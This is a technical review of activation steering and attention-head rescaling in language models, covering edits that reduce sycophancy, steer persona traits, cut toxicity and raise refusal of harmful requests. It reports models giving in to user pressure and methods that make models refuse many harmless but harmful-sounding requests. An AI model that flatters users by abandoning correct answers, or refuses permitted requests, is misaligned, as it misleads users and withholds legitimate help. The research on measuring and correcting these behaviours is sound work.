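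The evidence that editing reduces sycophancy is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the total. If that is right, the unedited Gemma gave in on 35 of 86 initially correct answers and the edited one on 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. In Llama, the count fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84. Gemma's second-answer accuracy rose by 18 questions, but in 10 of these it was correcting a wrong first answer, which is useful but isn't resistance to pressure.

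The researchers also did not compare the three sites at strengths that moved the output distribution equally far from the original. They measured this side effect for the head edits, and it grew with the strength in either direction. The same α can disturb the model slightly at one site and heavily at another, so some of the irregularity in the residual stream may come from edits that were too strong.

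### What one system prompt achieved

The system prompt told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. It left Gemma's sycophancy rate unchanged and cut Llama's by 14 points, about half as much as the head edit did. On second-answer accuracy, prompting came within 1.1 points of the head edit in Llama, a difference of about two questions.

Prompting also improved the first answers, from 52.4% to 62.8% correct in Gemma and from 51.8% to 58.5% in Llama. With the head edit, 54.8% of first answers were correct in Gemma and 51.2% in Llama. Someone who never challenges the model would therefore gain more from the prompt than from the head edit.

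The researchers then applied the best head settings to two other question sets: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ARC, a set of science questions. In Gemma, the head edit lowered the sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but by only 1 point on ARC, and the prompt didn't lower it on either set. In Llama, the two methods were about equal on MMLU, where the head edit lowered the rate from 63.9% to 58.8% and the prompt lowered it to 58.3%. The head edit did better on ARC, lowering the rate from 53.4% to 46.7%, compared with 49.6% for the prompt.

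The head edit was tuned more than the prompt. It used labelled conversations to train a probe for every head, then a search over strengths and numbers of heads, while the paper gives only one wording of the prompt. Wording strongly affected the results of the experiments on false capitals, so a search over prompts might well change the ranking. The experiment also doesn't test a prompt and an edit together.

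### Persona traits at equal coherence

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, included the level of side effects in their comparison. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards or away from six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). This study also adds vectors, each calculated as the average activation under system prompts designed to elicit the trait minus the average under neutral prompts.

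The researchers found the heads by tracking how the trait's direction in the residual stream changes from layer to layer. The direction turned sharply after one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. Within that block, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution to the trait vector with the whole block's vector. In each model, the same three heads scored high for all six traits, and they call these style modulation heads.

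Another language model rated each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The coherence rating was necessary because two edits with equal MMLU scores can have very different side effects. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream, MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent.

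The researchers varied the strength at each site and summarised the results in one number. Let t(c) be the strongest trait score that a site reaches with a coherence of at least c. The summary is the average of t(c) from c = 80 up to the highest coherence that all the sites reach. Suppose that limit is 95, and a site reaches a trait score of 60 at a coherence of 85 and 30 at a coherence of 95. Then t(c) is 60 between 80 and 85 and 30 between 85 and 95, and the average is

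(5·60 + 10·30)/15 = 40.

The table gives this summary for three of the 24 combinations of model, trait and direction. Higher numbers are better in every column, including suppression.

| Where the vector is added | Humorous, Qwen, amplified | Hallucinating, Llama, amplified | Humorous, Llama, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP block | 17.8 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
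| Output of the attention block | 28.9 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Style modulation heads | 60.7 | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| These heads and heads that oppose them | 41.1 | 25.9 | 88.7 |

Editing the style modulation heads gave the best score in 20 of the 24 combinations. Three of the four exceptions came from amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama, where editing the residual stream after attention gave better scores. When the researchers amplified harmful traits, editing the residual stream also sometimes did less damage to MMLU scores and instruction following.

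The apparent advantage of editing heads depends on what it is compared with. For suppressing humour in Llama, editing heads beats adding a vector to the residual stream by 59 points if the vector is added after the MLP block, but by only 6 if it is added after attention. Such edits are usually made after the MLP block, so a study that compared heads only with common practice would have found the much larger advantage.

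Larger models may need edits in more places. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers, rather than one, in both Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Adding to a head is a form of residual-stream steering

The difference between "editing heads" and "editing the residual stream" is smaller than it looks when the edit adds a vector. Let oᵢ be the output of head i and Wᵢ its part of the output matrix. The attention block adds the sum of all the oᵢWᵢ to the stream. If someone adds α·fᵢ to each chosen head, the block adds the same sum plus

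α·(the sum of fᵢWᵢ over the chosen heads).

This extra term is the same vector for every prompt. Adding a vector to three heads in one layer is therefore identical to adding a single steering vector to the residual stream just after that layer's attention block, at least in models like Qwen2.5 and Llama that don't normalise the block's output. The persona experiment compares two such vectors at this point. The vector for the whole attention output sums the terms from every head, and the vector for the head edit includes only three of those terms.

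Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to noise in the residual stream, which carries information on many subjects besides the trait. Dropping the other heads' terms would remove some of that noise, so the results fit this explanation. They support this as a better way to build a steering vector, but they aren't evidence that heads respond to edits in a special way. The head edits against sycophancy are likewise equivalent to adding fixed vectors to the residual stream, at several depths if the chosen heads are in different layers.

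Rescaling, by contrast, adds something different on each prompt. Izawa and colleagues tested rescaling by a factor of 0, which removes a head's output. They gave Qwen system prompts that ask for a trait and removed the high-scoring heads of layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect. The high-scoring heads therefore help express a trait that the prompt requests. It is much less certain that amplifying them would create the trait without such a prompt, because their output may then contain little of it to amplify.

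### Multiplying heads for colour, sentiment and quantity

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) used true rescaling, with one factor for all the chosen heads, to try to change how often certain kinds of words appear in LLaVA-NeXT-7B's photo captions.

To choose the heads for a concept such as colour, they took the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of colour words and tested how well combinations of these vectors reproduce each head's outputs. Their algorithm first picks the vector that best matches the outputs across all samples. It then repeatedly picks the one that best matches what is still unexplained, refitting the weights of all the picked vectors each time, usually for 50 rounds. The heads whose outputs vary mostly along the colour-word vectors rank highest.

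A factor of −1 reversed the chosen heads and a factor of 5 amplified them. The table gives the number of concept words in the captions and the caption quality, both relative to the unedited model. The quality measure, CIDEr, compares a caption with captions written by people.

| Concept | Heads | Words, factor −1 | Quality, factor −1 | Words, factor 5 | Quality, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
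| Colour | 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Colour | 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Colour | 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment | 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | 16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

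The choice of heads clearly mattered in both directions. For each setting, Basile and colleagues drew ten random sets of heads from the same layers, excluding the chosen heads. Typical random sets changed the word counts to between 0.88 and 1.32 times normal, and reversing them tended to increase the number of concept words slightly.

With 32 colour heads, the researchers also varied the factor from 2 to 8. Colour words became steadily more frequent and quality fell gradually, by at most 12% for factors up to 5. They chose 5 as a reasonable compromise. The effect varied less regularly with the number of heads. Amplification weakened from 8 to 16 colour heads, then strengthened from 16 to 32. Reversing 8 quantity heads hardly changed the frequency of quantity words, so it gave little indication that reversing 16 would almost eliminate them.

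Part of the measured loss in quality comes from the intended effect itself. If people mention the colours in a photograph, a caption without colour words will match theirs less well, even if it is otherwise good. The measure can also miss false details. Amplifying the quantity heads changed a caption about two women walking dogs into one about three people walking two dogs.

Other models needed different settings. In Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have fewer heads, editing 8 heads was usually more effective than editing 16 or 32, and editing larger sets sometimes ruined the text. In their captioning results for the additional models, Basile and colleagues omitted any setting where quality fell by half or more.

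Rescaling heads chosen for one kind of content also affected other tasks that involve it. Reversing heads chosen for recognising digits made LLaVA much worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. In Mistral-7B, reversing at least eight heads chosen for country names reduced the score on quiz questions with a country as the answer more than it reduced the score on other questions. When heads were chosen by a simpler method, the average logit they give to country names, reversing them reduced both scores equally. How specific an edit is depends on how the heads are selected as well as on the scaling factor.

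### Reversing heads that promote toxic words

Basile and colleagues used the same method, with a factor of −1, to make Mistral-7B's text less toxic. They had another language model collect offensive words from Mistral's responses and used these words to select the heads. The table gives the number of responses a classifier judged toxic, relative to the unedited model, on two sets of prompts designed to provoke such responses.

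| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts, chosen | RealToxicityPrompts, random | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, chosen | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Reversing 32 heads cut toxic responses by 34% on the first set and 51% on the second. Using 32 heads instead of 16 helped only on the second set. The effect extended to offensive words that the researchers had held out when choosing the heads, which fell to 0.72 and 0.56 of their normal frequency.

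Unlike the captioning experiment, the toxicity experiment doesn't measure text quality. Incoherent text would also count as non-toxic, so the figures don't show how much of the output is still useful. The paper compares ways of choosing heads but not ways of editing them. An instruction to avoid colour words or offensive language would have been a simple baseline for both experiments.

### Learning factors that make a model refuse

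Two methods learn the scaling factors from examples instead of having them set by hand. Both are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, including disguised ones.

*ASGuard* describes a repair for one known weakness. The researchers identified a few heads involved in the failures, then compared setting those heads' outputs to zero with learning a fixed factor for each channel. Each cell gives percentages for the unedited model, the model with the heads zeroed, and the model with the learned factors, in that order. The second column of figures is for harmless requests that sound harmful.

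| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 29 / 13 | 28.9 / 34.7 / 66.2 | 68.2 / 65.2 / 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 41 / 37 | 12.9 / 14.6 / 42.6 | 74.2 / 74.0 / 73.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 34 / 26 | 70.5 / 73.6 / 72.4 | 72.2 / 71.5 / 50.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 22 / 17 | 43.5 / 45.1 / 48.8 | 60.5 / 60.1 / 59.5 |

The learned factors blocked more harmful requests than removal did in all four models, but they had serious side effects in three. Llama and Qwen refused far more harmless requests, and Gemma lost 22 points on MMLU. The training data may explain much of the extra refusal. It contained only harmful requests paired with refusals, so nothing penalised a model for refusing everything. The full method fine-tunes the model with the factors in place and then takes the factors out, which restores the MMLU scores and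 leaves a fine-tuned model with no rescaling.

Obidov and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, using the unedited model's own answers as the targets for the harmless ones. Their factor for a head at one token is

s = 5^tanh(q·w/√d + b),

where q is the head's normalised query vector (which it uses to decide where to attend), d is the number of entries in q, and w and b are learned. If the sum in the brackets is 0, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. At 0.5 the factor is 2.1, at −0.5 it is 0.48, and it always stays between 0.2 and 5. This edit can't remove a head or reverse it.

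The researchers tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 harmful requests, 500 ordinary ones and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to shoot a goal in football. Rescaling 20% of the heads, using 30 training examples, raised the models' average refusal rate on harmful requests from 71.2% to 96.6%.

### One factor or many, fixed or variable

Obidov and colleagues trained several forms of rescaling on the same data, which allows a fairer comparison than results from separate papers. Giving each channel its own factor blocked 96.2% of harmful requests, about the same as using one factor per head. But the per-channel version refused 12.72% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, against 10.08% with one factor per head, and answered 95.9% of ordinary requests, against 97.7%. It refused more of the harmful-sounding requests in all five models, by about 5 points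 in Vicuna and Gemma and by 0.8 to 1.6 points, or two to four requests, in the other three. A plausible reason is that having many more factors makes it easier to overfit to 30 examples.

Letting the factor vary with the query vector mattered more. Fixed factors, learned together with the choice of heads, raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to only 82.9%, less than half the gain from variable factors. This agrees with the results on false capitals, where activation-dependent scalars came much closer to learned steering vectors than fixed scalars did. Variable factors limit forecasting in the same way in both cases.

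Rescaling 20% to 50% of the heads worked better than rescaling very few or all of them. With 30 training examples, refusal of harmful requests averaged 77.6% when the researchers rescaled 1% of the heads, 96.6% at 20%, 96.4% at 30%, 95.4% at 50% and 92.3% when they rescaled all of them. Training could leave most factors at 1 even with every head available, so the decline above 20% must come from how well the factors can be learned from few examples and how well they generalise. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20% of the heads is about 200, whereas the persona experiment edited three.

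Different sets of heads can work about equally well. Training with different random seeds gave almost the same refusal rates, but any two runs shared only 71% to 79% of their heads, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the researchers used heads chosen by the method from *ASGuard* and learned variable factors for them, the refusal rate was 94.7%, only 2 points lower. They did not train factors for randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the choice of heads and how much on the variable factors.

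### Fine-tuning as the alternative

Obidov and colleagues also compared their method with changes to the model's weights. The table gives averages over the five models, with 30 training examples. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training small additions to the weights. DDPO, an earlier method by the same group, appends a learned vector to the input of one layer.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | MMLU score |
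|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 | 57.7 |
| One variable factor per head | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 | 57.7 |
| *ASGuard* | 79.5 | 97.8 | 11.7 | 57.5 |
| DDPO | 96.0 | 91.2 | 12.2 | 55.4 |
| LoRA | 95.6 | 67.6 | 32.7 | 41.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 | 32.4 |

Four of the six rows have nearly the same refusal rate for harmful requests, so the other columns compare side effects at roughly equal success. Rescaling does best on these side effects, far better than fine-tuning.

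The fine-tuned models are a weak baseline, however. Full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU scores of four of the five models to about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. These models had stopped working properly, probably because they were trained eight times on the same 30 examples with all their weights free to change. Fewer passes or some ordinary text in the training data might have prevented this. The researchers also used 60 more examples to tune their settings, while DDPO kept its original settings. The method from *ASGuard* is at a further disadvantage because it was designed to repair one specific weakness.

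The fine-tuning results in *ASGuard* suggest a smaller gap between fine-tuning and rescaling. The researchers fine-tuned each model on two mixtures labelled 5/95 and 30/70, apparently the percentages of refusals and ordinary text. Neither mixture changed Llama's MMLU score much. With the first, Llama answered 21% of the harmful requests and refused 50.8% of the harmless ones. With the second, it answered 3% and refused 80.3%. Linear interpolation between these results suggests that a fine-tuned Llama that answered 13% of the harmful requests would refuse 64% of the harmless ones. With the learned channel factors, Llama also answered 13% of the harmful requests but refused 66% of the harmless ones, so the factors offered no better trade-off than a different mixture of training data would. In Qwen, the same calculation favours the factors, with 43% of harmless requests refused, compared with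 an interpolated 52% for fine-tuning.

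## Steering vectors added at increasing strength

Rescaling a head by a factor s adds (s − 1)·o to the residual stream, where o is the head's output. On any single prompt o is fixed, so rescaling is the same as adding o as a steering vector with strength s − 1. Results on how behaviour responds to steering strength therefore apply to rescaling on a single prompt. They may not hold across prompts, because o differs between prompts.

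In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived mathematically the shapes that the response to a steering vector can take, and compared the results with measurements in eleven language models.

### A model simple enough to solve

The steering vector v is a difference of means, the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't. The analysis replaces the transformer with a simpler model that has no layers, attention or normalisation. This model gives each context its own freely chosen vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. Steering adds αv to h, where α is the steering strength. The logits change from Wh to W(h + αv), so each one changes linearly with α.

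In the training data, each concept is a set of tokens that doesn't overlap with the others, such as lower-case, upper-case or Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other context, and the trained model reproduces these probabilities exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a definite set of words.

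Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the contexts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting ones. If p(z) is the token's probability before steering, its probability afterwards is

p(z)·e^(α·M(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens).

Under these assumptions, M is positive for every token in the target concept and for no other token.

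The formula explains why a token's probability can rise and then fall as α increases. The probability rises as long as the token's M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing α shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising, and a token's probability starts to fall once the average passes its M. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. All others peak exactly once, and tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than those inside it.

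### A probability that rises and falls

Suppose someone steers a model towards joy, and the next word can only be "ecstatic", "happy" or "tired". At strength *a*, their logits are −4 + 2*a*, −1 + *a* and 0.

| Strength a | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "tired" | "ecstatic" or "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
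| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" rises from 0.27 to 0.58 and then falls to 0.12, although its logit rises by 1 at every step. It falls because the logit of "ecstatic" rises twice as fast. With only two tokens, linear logits always give the S-shaped curve described earlier, but a third token can produce a peak. Someone who measured "happy" only at strengths of 0 and 4 would conclude that the edit had no effect.

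A curve can therefore reverse even if every logit responds linearly. This could in principle explain the reversal in Llama's association strength, which Floro and Benedetto calculated from three answer options.

### Whole concepts and general damage

The last column of the table rises at every step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this is always so in their model: the total probability of the target concept increases with α along a roughly S-shaped curve, even while individual words in it peak and decline. A concept whose tokens all have lower M than every other token becomes steadily less likely. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of M disappears at both extremes. (The paper's text describes this last case as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives a probability of zero.)

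They measure general damage by cross-entropy, the average prediction loss. For small α, it increases by

½·α²·(the variance of M over the next token, averaged over contexts).

The formula has no term proportional to α, because a model that already predicts its training data perfectly can only get worse. Damage therefore starts slowly and accelerates, while the intended effect usually starts at once. If the probabilities at α = 0 in the joy example are the true ones, raising α from 0 to 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the probability of the two joyful words and 0.03 to the cross-entropy. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 14 points to the probability, but 0.11 to the cross-entropy. The formula gives a total cross-entropy increase of 0.117 at α = 1, which is already somewhat below the true figure of 0.140.

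At very large strengths, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. In a real transformer, normalisation prevents this. Every later layer receives a normalised stream, so its output stays bounded as α grows, and α·v eventually outweighs everything else in the stream. The final normalisation then removes the stream's length and leaves only the direction of v, so the logits approach fixed values that are the same for every prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off.

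### What eleven models confirmed

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built steering vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Their models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. In the main experiments, they built each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model had generated from an empty prompt. They added the vector to the residual stream at every position of the prompt.

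Cross-entropy agreed best with the theory. On a million tokens of web text, it was lowest near α = 0 in every model, rose in both directions and levelled off at large strengths. MMLU scores fell as the researchers steered towards evil.

They plotted the eight single tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. Most of these peaked at a lower strength and a few rose throughout, as predicted. Choosing tokens that are likely at 200 guarantees some rise, but not an earlier peak. The theory was less accurate about which tokens would dominate. The tokens with the highest M generally dominated only when the edit was at the last layer. After edits in early layers, the words that rose were often unrelated to the concept.

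The S-shaped curve for whole concepts had the most exceptions, and the paper describes this prediction as "more often true than false". To test it, the researchers generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Curves were less regular for difficult concepts such as lying, for early layers and for Llama 2. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated before words related to the concept became dominant.

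When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge's score for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and most of it disappeared when the researchers gave the judge clearer instructions and examples. The original instructions also required the judge to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score doesn't mean that the text was usable.

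These tests concern the shape of the curves. The paper doesn't calculate in advance the strength at which a given word will peak in a real model, and that strength also differs between prompts. To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the point where the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt, then looking below that point for the strongest effect whose damage stays within a chosen limit. This narrows the search but still requires running the edited model.

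### Which results carry over to rescaling

The results for single tokens also hold for each prompt separately, as long as the logits respond linearly. Each token's slope is then the head's direct contribution to its logit, and these slopes replace M. As s increases, the probability of any token whose slope lies between the lowest and highest has one peak. That peak may fall at a negative factor or far above any factor in use, so the measured curve will look monotonic in those cases.

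The guarantee for whole concepts doesn't carry over to rescaling a head. It requires every token in the target concept to have a higher M than every token outside it, and M to be the same for all prompts. But a head's slopes depend on what it writes on the current prompt. A head that copies names raises "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, so no fixed set of words must become more likely as s increases. Even if the set is defined separately for each prompt, a word outside it may have a higher slope than a word in it.

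The result for general damage also applies to rescaling, where a second argument supports it without assuming a perfect model. Rescaling a head by s is the same as multiplying its part of the output matrix by s, and training adjusts that matrix to reduce the loss. If training has converged, the average training loss has zero slope at s = 1, so on text like the training data, the damage from a small change should grow roughly with (s − 1)². Loss on a particular task can have a nonzero slope at s = 1, so a small change in s may improve it.

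At very large factors, rescaling has a different effect from steering. The residual stream approaches the direction of o, which still depends on the prompt, so the output need not become the same for every prompt.

The two kinds of edit also differ in their units. A steering strength of 2 has no fixed meaning, because the length of the residual stream varies between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore describes an edit whose size is a fraction of the current activation's length:

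h + α·‖h‖·v,

where v has length 1. At α = 0.5, the added vector is always half as long as the activation. This makes strengths easier to compare, but the amount added now varies with the prompt, as it does in rescaling.

### One vector for four tasks

The theory assumes that a steering vector stands for one concept and that a greater strength means more of it. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Chris Olah of Anthropic has stated two principles behind the hypothesis: the length of a vector along a concept's direction represents the concept's intensity, and the sum of two concepts' vectors represents their combination.

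Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample to each. In the first experiment, adding a single vector at four different strengths steered a language model to four different tasks, one of which was to write responses with a negative sentiment. At each strength, the vector steered only to the corresponding task. In the second, two vectors each steered to a task of their own, but their sum steered to a third, unrelated task.

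Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, leaving the model unchanged. The training objective rewarded a high probability for the desired responses and included a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Such a penalty usually limits how far the steered model departs from the original. The trained vector can point in any direction that produces the required behaviour at the required strengths, so unlike a difference of means, it doesn't have to resemble an average of the model's activations.

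One objection is that such vectors are unnatural. If the model never represents anything along these directions, we may learn little from its reaction to them about how it represents concepts. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are no more natural, since the mean of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. He adds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and better preserve the quality of the text. He thinks anyone who considers the distinction essential should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, which he accepts may be possible.

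The reply is convincing for someone choosing a steering method, because the better method can produce vectors whose effect changes completely with strength. It is less convincing as evidence about the concepts a model normally uses, because a direction can steer well without carrying information in the unedited model. Stoehr and colleagues found that five vectors trained on the same prompt all pointed in different directions, so this kind of training evidently has many solutions.

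Both patterns can also occur when the logits respond linearly, so they do not by themselves prove a non-linear response. In the joy example, the logits are linear, yet the most likely word is "tired" below a strength of 1, "happy" between 1 and 3, and "ecstatic" above 3. With linear logits, adding two vectors for different tasks can also produce a third task. For example, an ordinary next word might have a logit of 1, and the opening words of three tasks might have logits of 0. One vector adds 2 to the first task's word and 1.5 to the third's. Another adds 2 to the second task's word and 1.5 to the third's. Each vector alone makes its own task's word the most likely, but together they give the three words logits of 2, 2 and 3, so the third task's word becomes the most likely.

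This toy example covers only the first word of a response. Hewitt's vectors changed whole responses, and he may well be right to attribute the results to highly non-linear processing inside the model. In either case, a vector's effect at one strength may not continue at another, and the effects of two vectors may not combine.

Hewitt's experiments show that a model can respond to a single direction in four unrelated ways at different strengths, so an orderly change in behaviour between two scaling factors doesn't guarantee what will happen at a factor outside that range. They don't show how common such directions are, or that any attention head writes along one. Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, whereas a head's output was shaped by ordinary training, in which later layers learned to use it at roughly its normal size. He also says that his results don't rule out some directions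 being truly linear. Finding out whether heads behave like his vectors would require rescaling them over a wide range while measuring several unrelated behaviours. Most experiments on heads measure only one intended behaviour and general quality, so they could miss a change to a different task.

### The weight edit written by GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, an edit to a small model's weights turned out to be something between adding a vector and rescaling. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient-based training. The small model tends to repeat the same reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues present this as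 evidence that language models can read and write the weights of neural networks directly.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and the difference, scaled to length 1, gave a looping direction u. It then edited the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19. For some of the neurons in each block, Astra replaced w, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, with

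w − α·(u·w)·u.

This edit multiplies the part of w that lies along u by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. If it covers every neuron in the block, it is exactly equivalent to rescaling one part of the block's output by s = 1 − α. Astra tried several values of α on training problems, and converting them to scaling factors gives a short response curve.

| Neurons edited in each layer | Factor for the part along u | Accuracy |
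|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 9% |
| All | 0 | 33% |
| All | −1 | 43% |
| All | −2 | 48% |
| 64 | −5 | 55% |

With all neurons edited, accuracy rose by 24 points, then 10, then 5. A straight line through the first two values would have given 57% at a factor of −1 and 81% at −2. Astra tested each setting on a fresh batch of problems, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A random direction gave 12.5% accuracy, which is good evidence that the choice of u mattered. The final edit used the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text.

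The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. The unedited model hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems, and the edited one on 33%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off, as it is by default. In Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. The edit removed an obstacle to an ability that Qwen already had. The improvement doesn't conflict with the theorem about general damage, which concerns how well a model predicts training text, not how well it scores on a task.

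### A push that depends on the activation

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra was in effect combining known steering methods with well-chosen synthetic data. They show that the edit pushes the activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. In Barry's notation, the edited block adds (v·m)·u to the stream, where u is the fixed direction, m lists the block's neuron activations and v contains one number per neuron.

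Hsu and Belkin, two of the four authors, had already developed a general method of this kind with others. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replace an activation h with

h + (c·h + c₀)·d,

where d is a fixed direction of length 1, and training sets the vector c and the number c₀. If c is zero, this is an ordinary steering vector of strength c₀. If c₀ is zero and c equals γ·d, the edit multiplies the part of h along d by 1 + γ, which is rescaling. Other values of c let one feature of the activation determine how far the edit pushes along another.

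A single MLP neuron has the same structure, which is why Shone and Dunlap describe it as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Rescaling a neuron therefore changes the strength of a fixed steering vector in proportion to how active the neuron already is. Rescaling an attention head is less constrained, since both the direction and the length of the head's output vector can change with the prompt.

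Hsu and colleagues compared variable and fixed strengths on eleven tasks in four models, using the same directions for both. The variable strength did better on nearly every combination of model and task. On several tasks it could steer the model along a random direction, though usually less well. A trained strength c can therefore produce some of the effect that might otherwise be credited to the direction. Wang and colleagues also improved Astra's edit by training the strength while keeping the direction fixed.

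Because the size of the push is linear in v, it can be calculated at every token from activations recorded in the unedited model. Barry used this to replace Astra's eight-hour search for v with an optimisation problem, whose solution is the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely moves productive tokens. The solution changed 8 neurons per layer instead of 64 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The calculation predicts the push but not the resulting accuracy, so Barry still had to tune the settings on 128 separate problems.

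The less the activations vary, the closer such an edit comes to adding a fixed vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to choose and train small sets of weights in the same Qwen model. The edits concentrated on channels whose activations are almost constant, so changing the weights there adds nearly the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

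The strength of Syed's edits made little difference at the 32,768-token limit. The full-strength edits scored about 46% on MATH-500, and a half-strength edit scored 47%. Astra's edit alone scored 52%, and combining it with Syed's half-strength edit raised the score to 62%.
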